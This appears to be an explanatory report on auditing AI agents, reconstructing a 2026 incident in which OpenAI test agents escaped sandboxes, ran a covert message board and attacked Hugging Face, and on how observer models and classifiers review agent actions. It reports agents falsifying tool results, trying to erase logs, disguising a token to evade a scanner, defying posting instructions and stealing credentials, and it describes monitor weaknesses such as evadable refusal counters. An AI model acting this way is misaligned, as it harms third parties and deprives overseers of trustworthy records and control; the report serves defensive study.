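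Better cryptography wouldn't reveal an action that an agent left out of its log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves this by comparing two cases. In the first, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the second, it also sends a third email without approval and doesn't log it. The log, including its hashes and signatures, is identical in both cases, so no rule that reads only that log can tell whether a person approved every email.

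A record from a different writer can distinguish the two cases. In a worked example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. An auditor looks up each logged email at the gateway to check whether it was sent, and each gateway entry in the log to check whether the log is missing anything. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao and colleagues leave the question open until another record identifies the sender.

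It takes much less evidence to refute a claim about an agent than to support one. For example, one email missing from a complete list of approvals disproves the claim that a person approved every email the agent sent. To support that claim, an auditor has to match every email to an approval and needs a gateway that no email can bypass.

Dai and colleagues built a second record for coding agents. A program outside the harness logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with the processes that ran and the files that changed. Comparing this second record with the harness's own exposed all 28 false records. In a harder test, for which the researchers fixed their rules before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented text flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

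Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. On an earlier set of records, Claude Sonnet 5, given only the harness's account, detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%.

When the researchers gave a model the comparison's rules and asked it to insert falsehoods the comparison would miss, the model succeeded every time it reused a genuine sentence from the record. A one-line change to the rules stopped this but caused a few false alarms. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although the researchers estimate that 1.08 times would suffice. No run lasted more than seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to agents that work for days.

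An operator could rewrite the ledger as well as the log. When a company rents a model, the model's provider may keep its own copy of each call, which could reveal such changes. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the ledger exactly. An AI developer that tests its own model has no such independent record, because it is both operator and provider.

Two records can also agree because both contain the same falsehood. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the log, so the ledger of model traffic contained the false result. The separate record of processes exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it included the test program's exit code, which indicated failure.

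### Falsified results in the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents falsified tool results in their own transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the agents involved in the Hugging Face intrusion and found falsified tool results in at least 96, or about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed one word appears to have printed another. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, but OpenAI had not set up that check.

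All the falsifications METR found involved small tests. The results were already false when they entered the transcripts, so a hash chain over those transcripts would still have passed verification.

Some agents also wanted to remove earlier evidence. They could edit the logs inside their own containers, but realised that these were not the authoritative record. METR found no case of an agent successfully deleting or editing its transcript during the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July.

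METR is cautious about both findings. It relied on AI models to search the transcripts, and they missed several falsifications that the investigators knew about. Everyone may have missed subtler ones. Some agents also tried to force a reset of their container, which would have wiped recent history from the transcript, and a successful attempt might have left no evidence. Agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems after 13 July. However, METR argues that if agents had gone beyond small tests, they would probably have left some moderately serious cases, and it found none.

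OpenAI's report on the incident also describes attempts by agents to erase or alter their outputs and message logs. It says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is compatible with METR's account of deletion, but hard to reconcile with the falsified results METR found in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied.

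They may be describing different logs. The scorer in this exercise didn't read transcripts, so a false result in one couldn't have misled it. OpenAI's monitors may also read a separate copy. The scope may differ too, since OpenAI's statement covers only attempts it observed and appears in a passage about both training runs and evaluations. But OpenAI writes that METR's work informed its analysis, so it probably knew about the 96 transcripts.

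The evidence best fits a narrow reading of "affected", in which no agent changed an entry after the system had stored it. Both accounts can be true under that reading, but neither document confirms it, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. OpenAI could settle the question by disclosing whether its monitors' copies of those 96 transcripts contain the same false results.

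## Rebuilding an incident from the logs

Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR each reconstructed the July 2026 intrusion from different records. Hugging Face recovered a log of the intruder's actions. OpenAI used its own systems' logs and the agents' transcripts. METR examined about 1,300 of those transcripts and the messages the agents sent one another. OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of this behaviour more than once before the attack began.

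### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI runs its test agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from one another and, for many tasks, from the internet. The agents could still install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Many agents shared this store, so one could leave a file there for another to find.

OpenAI dates the first such file to 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and began adding their own, and the store gradually became a message board. The agents didn't need to exploit a security flaw, because OpenAI had given them a shared login for the store.

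By 26 May, some agents had also found a way through the store to the internet, partly by using information from the board. At about the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report mentions no response.

A month later, on 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the store while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The first automated alert came the next day, when a security tool detected a port sweep, a scan for ways into other machines on the network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

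The agents kept their administrator access for another week. Late on 4 July, their traffic overwhelmed the store, and an alert on 5 July started a second investigation. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and programs that the agents had installed. OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt store online early on 6 July, with the known flaw blocked and the shared login removed from new runs. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

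These repairs closed one route but did not address the agents' tendency to look for others. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board at this point, although responders had identified it ten days earlier, on 27 June. The people who could have questioned the restart therefore did not have this information. The logs contained another hint from around midday on 6 July, when the rebuilt store rejected three requests for outside addresses.

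Stopping the June run would probably not have prevented the later attack by itself. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of that attack while agents had the message board and unintended internet access, and the July agents built a new board without needing the old one. A halt on 27 June would have helped only if it had led someone to ask why agents on separate tasks were cooperating.

### The attack and the alert of 19 July

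The new ExploitGym runs involved tens of thousands of agents. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents had reached the internet again about three hours after the earliest run in METR's data began. They also set up a new message board on 8 July, using the names of folders in the store as messages.

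By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online and posted them on the board. The next day, agents obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers through a malicious dataset, and by 16:07 UTC they were running commands there. Within 13 hours, they had gone from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied further credentials and some private data before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

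Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the intruder as an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

OpenAI's next alert, which was not directly related to Hugging Face, came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual calls to an identity service by accounts connected with the package store. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and they continued after the alert. According to the timeline in OpenAI's report, they were stealing access tokens at 14:43. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. They took control of an underlying server at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the runs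 at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI says these actions played no part in the Hugging Face attack, which had ended six days earlier. OpenAI's own discovery of the attack therefore depended on the agents later setting off an alarm by doing something else. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

### How the two investigations joined

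OpenAI's investigators were trying to find out how agents had forged administrator credentials for the package store. They followed the evidence to one customer's account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had found the customer's password online and used the account to store tools and stolen data. OpenAI began a controlled process to preserve the files and remove them from public view.

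On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and told the company so it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. It had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package store and the same Organization 1 account.

The matching credentials alone might have been a coincidence, because some of the agents' credentials had been publicly exposed and an unrelated attacker could have found them too. The hostname was stronger evidence because it belonged to OpenAI, and the account showed that both companies were looking at the same storage. Together, the credentials, hostname and account made a second attacker unlikely.

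OpenAI's report doesn't give the date Hugging Face first saw the hostname. If it was before 17 July, when the two companies were already in contact, they might have made the connection three days sooner by exchanging a few technical details.

The delays differed greatly from one event to the next:

| Event | Date (UTC) | Who discovered it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request to other agents | 12 May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | About 2 weeks |
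| Administrator access to the package store | 26 June | OpenAI responders, 5 July | 9 days |
| Internet access through the rebuilt store | 8 July | OpenAI, no earlier than 19 July | At least 11 days |
| First commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Up to 2 days |
| The same commands, as the work of OpenAI's agents | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 days |

Hugging Face discovered the attack much faster than OpenAI did. Hugging Face saw an intruder in its live systems, whereas OpenAI was running agents whose job was to attack software, so it could more easily explain away hostile-looking activity. OpenAI's three automated alerts all came from effects on its infrastructure (a scan, an outage and odd identity calls) rather than from the agents' messages or reasoning, where the plan was plainly visible. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted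 a faster response, and has since adopted a stricter rule for pausing flagged activity.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face's security tools produce a constant stream of signals, most of them harmless. A language model triages them, picking out those that deserve attention. Hugging Face reports that this system flagged the intrusion by correlating several signals. The company does not say when the first alert came, but it later changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

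The company then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents built a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. They also extracted indicators of compromise, which are details that can reveal the same intruder elsewhere. The hostname and storage account that later connected the two cases are examples.

A fuller technical timeline followed on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its main figures, which are about 17,600 recovered actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Clustering makes such a log easier to review. At one minute per item, an analyst would take 293 hours to read the separate actions and 105 hours to read the clusters.

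noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) breaks the actions down by day. There were 3,779 on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July, then 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. METR, working from the message board, also found that activity peaked on 11 July. That agreement is reassuring because the two counts came from separate records.

Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs in a code sandbox that the agents had used, and its total includes only the actions it could recover. Evidence from a sandbox that the agents controlled is strongest where other logs confirm it.

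Hugging Face estimates that its analysis agents did in hours what would usually take days. Its disclosure gives no error rate for the agents' work.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and used it on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident.

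Filters on cyber-related requests also interfered with METR's analysis at OpenAI, until OpenAI gave METR access without the filters. A company that rents its models can't count on getting a similar exemption during an attack.

Hugging Face's log was less informative about the agents' motive. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, the company concludes that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thinks the agents were more interested in how the test's automated scorer worked. They could already generate correct answers but wanted to get past a transcript check that they wrongly expected.

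METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The model identified learning about the scorer as the main motive for around 60% of them, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts as the main motive for roughly 30%. METR didn't check these classifications closely and says that the two motives were often hard to separate. However, OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to obtain solutions. Copying private test data would serve either purpose, so investigators can't determine the motive from a log of actions alone.

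### How METR rebuilt the agents' activity

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their first source was the message board. OpenAI had copied the relevant part of the package store on 20 July, and the copy contained about 20 million entries. The agents had started their messages with "zz" to put them at the top of the list, because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. Filtering for that prefix left about 1.2 million entries.

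Most of these were fragments of files, because the agents had to split each file across hundreds or thousands of folder names. METR's software identified 5,855 files but could decode only 4,489, because the rest were incomplete or corrupted. It also identified about 63,000 other messages. With help from an OpenAI researcher, METR examined the remaining 18.8 million entries and concluded that they didn't look like deliberate communication.

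Choosing the right transcripts took longer. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which its staff found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. METR tested this selection by drawing 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack. It could trace only three of the 15 to the supplied transcripts, and a more thorough search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the selection covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

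For the final visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search, selecting every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the name of the message-board folder followed by "zz". This produced 1,196 transcripts, or about 1,300 with the earlier ones. The first search could find only the kinds of behaviour that staff already knew about. The simpler search looked for agents opening the folder, which every agent had to do to use the board. It could still miss agents that communicated only by other means, such as through files on outside services.

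#### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these within the time and computing power available. METR instead looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. For an action between two such moments, it assumed that every step had taken equally long:

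t = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the number of steps from t₁ to the action. Suppose an agent sees the time at 10:00 and again, 40 steps later, at 10:20. The formula places the tenth step at 10:05. But if the first step was a command that ran for 15 minutes, and the remaining five minutes were split equally among the other steps, the tenth step finished at about 10:16.

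METR tested the method by hiding one known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. These trials overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together and the hidden one usually had near neighbours. METR therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times METR had read directly from transcripts were accurate to within seconds, and the ten it had estimated were accurate to within a few minutes.

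#### Estimating what was missing

To measure how complete the final set was, METR drew another 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The agent found the action for 93 messages. For six others, it found only a likely author, and one remained unexplained. Some of the six were written after the likely author's transcript broke off, and others during periods that a container reset had erased. METR's table of these exceptions adds up to one more than the total in its text.

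METR concluded that its transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity and captured a little over 90% of the activity itself. The sample had only 100 messages, so a result of 93 is compatible with a true figure between about 86% and 97%. A separate calculation of the time lost to resets suggested a loss of 3–4%, which is consistent with that range.

The test covers only messages that were still on the board when OpenAI copied it. Agents had gained administrator access to the system by 19 July, one day before the copy, and could have deleted entries. METR found failed attempts to delete messages but no successful ones, and considers significant tampering unlikely. However, it had no transcripts from 19 July to check this against.

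#### Searching the transcripts with models

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search all of them for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. For each passage it flagged, the model wrote an explanation and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-scoring passages and a random sample of the rest, and summarised them in a report. The researchers read these reports and checked selected passages themselves.

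The whole investigation used about $400,000 in model credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, and the agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. METR says people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

### Errors by the analysis agents

The agents' mistakes were sometimes hard to detect. While preparing an early chart, one agent overlooked a large amount of data, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool results, which METR discovered only when it followed up on that search during its final visit.

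Small changes in a question could greatly change the answer. METR's published estimate is that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches had put the figure at around 50%, but they used looser criteria, and some also counted other ways of tampering with the scorer. Neither figure is simply wrong, but each gives a different impression of how common the behaviour was.

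METR was especially concerned that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it a harmless diagnostic test. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The agent that proposed the change had received approval on the message board from the other agents involved in the attack. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the incident, it cited this approval as a reason the first account may have overstated the problem.

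An investigator who relied on such summaries could judge the agents' intentions too charitably. METR warns that the summaries may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. METR did not notice the model lying about the transcripts, but isn't confident that it would have caught such a lie. Using an unrelated model for part of the work would have reduced this risk, though not the risk of ordinary mistakes. METR believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. It is less confident in its account of this incident than in its accounts of simpler ones.

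The most dependable findings are therefore the ones that don't rest on a model's judgement alone. The researchers could confirm the timing method against OpenAI's exact times, and anyone with the data could repeat the search for the folder name. Statements about how often agents thought or intended something deserve more caution.

### What the records lacked

#### Times

METR had to estimate when agents acted because the action times were missing. Some agents appear to have falsified a tool result before the agent whose technique later spread across the message board, but METR couldn't determine whether they were first or its estimates were wrong. Another event appeared to predate the board, which METR now attributes to an error in the data or its classification. Recording the time of each tool call would have avoided both problems and taken up very little space.

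Even exact times need labels that make clear which event they refer to. OpenAI's timeline puts the first write to the new message board at 16:01 on 8 July, while METR dates the board's first message to about 23:00. METR found that the board's founder had spent about seven hours experimenting with folders before it wrote to anyone. The earlier time therefore probably refers to the first test folder and the later one to the first real message, but someone comparing only the timelines would see a contradiction.

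#### Resets and early endings

A container reset returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent activity from the transcript. The agent's messages stayed on the message board, which was outside the container. In one transcript, an agent finds messages it wrote but doesn't remember sending. METR could detect gaps like this only because the message board provided a second record.

Some transcripts also broke off early. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process killed them, but doesn't know why, or what answers the agents would have submitted. If the logs had recorded the reason each run ended, METR would know why the agents stopped.

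#### Identity

The agents shared a login, so the package store's log couldn't show which agent had left a note. OpenAI stopped giving this login to new runs after the July outage, but agents could use parts of the rebuilt store without signing in, so the change didn't give each agent an identity.

METR had to match the text of each message with the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The agents signed many messages with names they had chosen. METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent, and became confident that this was usually true only after it had the larger set of transcripts.

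On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then adopted digital signatures, and by the end of the day 19 had published keys and signed 429 messages. The signatures showed which messages came from the same key holder, but not which run held the key, so an investigator still needed the transcripts.

#### Rebuilt systems

OpenAI told METR that switching to a new package store on 6 July had wiped all the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI's report states that the company preserved the old store's storage. Both can be true if the new store started empty and OpenAI kept the old disks. The report gives exact times for events on the old store, which is consistent with this explanation. But METR received only one transcript from before the switch and saw no board activity from the ten days before it, so the account of May and June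 rests on OpenAI's investigation alone.

The files from the Organization 1 account show the value of preserving evidence before cleaning up. If OpenAI had simply deleted them, its responders would not have found the Hugging Face credentials there on 20 July.

OpenAI also cut off access to the research model behind most of the attack. This was a sensible precaution, but it kept METR from questioning the model or restarting it from a point in a transcript to test an explanation. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers had no access either.

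Evidence left in a running system can be dangerous as well as useful. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package store. They used these to regain administrator access.

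## How an observer model reviews an agent

After the July attack, METR used models to read the transcripts. An observer model reads an agent's transcript in a similar way, but while the agent is still working and somebody can stop it. The observer's usefulness depends on the text it receives, the rules it applies and what the harness does with its answer.

### Inputs, policy and threshold

The smallest useful input for an observer model is one tool call. At call 143 of the nightly-report run, that would be a query for twenty customers' names and email addresses. If the observer also received the previous ten calls, its input would include call 138, in which the agent opened the file containing the old password. If it received the whole transcript, it could also compare the query with what the engineer had asked the agent to do.

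Action-level review means judging one tool call at a time, while trajectory-level review means judging what a whole sequence of actions is working towards. An action-level reviewer may still read a lot of history, but only to decide about one call.

The observer also needs a written policy. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called the classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user, and companies write its policy in plain English. Anthropic arranges the rules in this order:

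1. Hard-deny rules block an action whatever the user has asked for.
2. Soft-deny rules block an action unless an exception or the user's request overrides them.
3. Allow rules are the exceptions to soft-deny rules.
4. A request from the user that describes the exact action clears any soft-deny rule that still applies.

For example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a software project, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. The policy also lists the storage, code repositories and internet domains that the company trusts. The classifier needs this list to tell an upload to the company's own storage from a leak.

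Claude Code ignores policy entries in a project's settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise include rules approving an attack. Developers can still add allow rules to their personal settings, and these can override the company's soft-deny rules. A retailer that wanted to forbid borrowed passwords outright would therefore need a hard-deny rule.

An observer may answer yes or no, name the rule an action breaks, or give a score. A score needs a threshold, the level at which the harness acts. If an observer rates call 143 at 6 out of 10 for suspicion, the harness flags it at a threshold of 5 but not at 7. A lower threshold catches more bad actions but also interrupts more harmless ones. OpenAI set the model that reviews its programmers' code to raise fewer false alarms, even though it misses slightly more problems, because people stop using a defence that is slow or noisy.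 A lower threshold makes more sense for customer records, especially if a false alarm only means that the agent has to try again.

When the observer raises a flag, the harness can block the call and give the agent the reason, pause the run and ask the user, or alert a security team. It also needs a rule for when the observer fails to respond, such as Claude Code's, which is to block the action.

### When the review happens

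| Time of review | Delay for the agent | Harm it can still prevent at call 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call runs | The agent waits for each reviewed call | The reading of the records |
| Soon after, during the run | None unless the observer raises a flag | Further reading, and copying or sending the records |
| In a batch the next morning | None | The same thing happening in later runs |

Only review before the call keeps the records private, and on a long run the delay can be small. According to its log, the nightly-report agent took about 132 seconds per call up to call 143. If each review took three seconds, reviewing every call would lengthen the run by about 2%. A programmer waiting for a quick edit would notice the delay more. Claude Code limits it by skipping review of file reads and most edits in the project's own folder, so the delay mainly affects shell commands and network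 operations.

Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has expanded its review of actions that agents have already taken. Monitors examine the agents' reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity, and OpenAI aims for staff to be notified within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The nightly-report agent would make about 27 more calls in that hour, so this process would be too slow to protect the customer records. It is better suited to catching harm that builds up over days. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

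A batch review comes too late to stop anything in the same run, but it can compare runs. If one agent left a note in a package store, it might look like a curiosity, but similar notes in hundreds of transcripts would show that agents were using the store as a message board.

### Why long runs strain action-level review

When OpenAI gave its staff limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, it found that the model often kept trying after the sandbox blocked it, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user.

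In one test, the agent worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then opened a public submission. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

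In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the server that scored the task. A scanner blocked the first attempt after detecting an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them while the program ran, so the complete token never appeared in one place. Joining two pieces of text is ordinary programming, so a reviewer who saw only that step would have little reason to object. But the model wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning trace that it was getting round the scanner.

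A reviewer's errors also matter more when an agent keeps trying. Suppose an agent rewords a forbidden action each time the reviewer blocks it, and each version has a 5% chance of getting through. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A reviewer that considers the attempts together has more evidence, because repeated rewording is itself suspicious.

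OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like these and built new tests from the failures. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so it trained the model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the run and let it continue if the alarm was false.

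Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity, but it gives no counts. The model also didn't necessarily attempt the same thing in each replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. The severity ratings are debatable, since in one missed case the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on a machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access returned.

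OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day its responders linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring of reasoning and long sessions on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research runs such as the ExploitGym tests.

### Fitting a long transcript into an observer

The nightly-report transcript is too long for a 200,000-token context window, so the retailer could split it into blocks of 70 calls. The agent discovers the password in the second block (calls 71 to 140) and uses it in the third (calls 141 to 200), so an observer reading each block separately might find nothing wrong with either.

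Overlapping the blocks by twenty calls would put both events in the same block. Later blocks would still lack the engineer's request from the start of the run, so every block should also begin with the task and its limits.

Subagents split a run in a similar way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, inside a subagent, the parent agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never requested looks authorised to the classifier. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for. It also reviews each action as it happens and the full history at the end. If the final review finds a problem, the parent still receives the subagent's report, with a warning attached.

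A summary can cover the whole run, but it loses detail. For example, "The agent read the job's settings" accurately summarises call 138 but omits the password. If the agent writes the summary, the observer also receives the agent's interpretation of events. Compaction can cause a similar loss in Claude Code, where the classifier rereads the user's stated limits from the transcript at every check. Anthropic warns that compaction may remove the message containing those limits, in which case the agent and the classifier would both lose them at the same time.

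In layered reading, one model takes notes on each block and a second model reads the notes, returning to the original text where something looks odd. The second model can recover details that the notes mention too briefly, but it can't recover details the notes leave out unless it also reads some blocks chosen at random.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. When the agent asks to go beyond those limits, Auto-review sends the request to a separate model instead of a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found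 a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because it optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which puts pressure on that agent to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether the requested action should run.

According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which usually includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and outputs. The reviewer can also make read-only checks, but rarely does. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. Neither *Auto-review* nor Trębacz and colleagues explain why, but withholding it prevents the agent's private justifications from influencing the decision. The agent's visible updates can still influence it, as can an attacker's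 text in a tool output. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but Trębacz and colleagues don't describe these methods.

When the reviewer refuses a request, it returns its reason, and Codex instructs the agent not to seek the same outcome through a workaround. Codex interrupts the turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. Any other outcome resets the count of consecutive refusals. An agent that mixed harmless requests with forbidden ones, and kept refusals below ten in every 50, could therefore keep making forbidden requests. A user can approve a single retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry and may refuse it again.

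Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review to catch a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make its request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed. The July agents were less subtle, and in preliminary experiments OpenAI found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the incident. Those agents had no reviewer, though, and might have behaved differently if one had kept blocking them.

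### Auto mode in Claude Code

Whether Claude Code reviews an action depends mainly on the action's type. It first applies the user's fixed rules for what to allow, refuse or ask about. Most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder then go ahead, and the classifier reviews nearly everything else. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as a rule allowing any Python command, because an agent could do almost anything under them without review.

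The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except lookups such as file reads. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user had already approved something. It also removes tool results, because an attacker's instructions usually arrive in them. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control of the agent.

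When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request, perhaps because a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own interpretation. With only tool calls as input, the classifier had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

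An observer model can often detect a problem just by comparing the agent's action with the user's request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which a user requested read-only access to billing information. The agent chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked the command because it didn't match the request.

Without tool results, however, the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this because leaving out tool results protects the classifier from hostile text. Claude Code also gives the classifier some trusted facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks whether any unsaved work exists and passes on the result.

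The classifier is supposed to judge a command by what it would do. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier examines the script's contents. This helps with scripts that perform many actions in one call, but a script's later steps can still depend on data that the classifier hasn't received.

Auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. Anthropic's engineers originally described ending the process in that case, but according to the current documentation, Claude Code refuses the action and the agent keeps working.

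### Combining cheap and strong observers

A strong model that reasons about every action is slow, while a cheaper model that answers quickly makes more mistakes. Many systems therefore run a quick check first and send only the suspicious cases to a more thorough one.

Claude Code's classifier reviews an action in two passes over the same text. On the first pass it answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it makes a second pass with careful reasoning, and that answer determines whether the action is blocked. The second pass can reuse most of the processing from the first because only the final instruction differs.

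This arrangement removes false alarms at the cost of some real ones. If the first stage flags a share r₁ of the truly bad actions, and the second confirms a share r₂ of those, the two together catch:

r = r₁ × r₂

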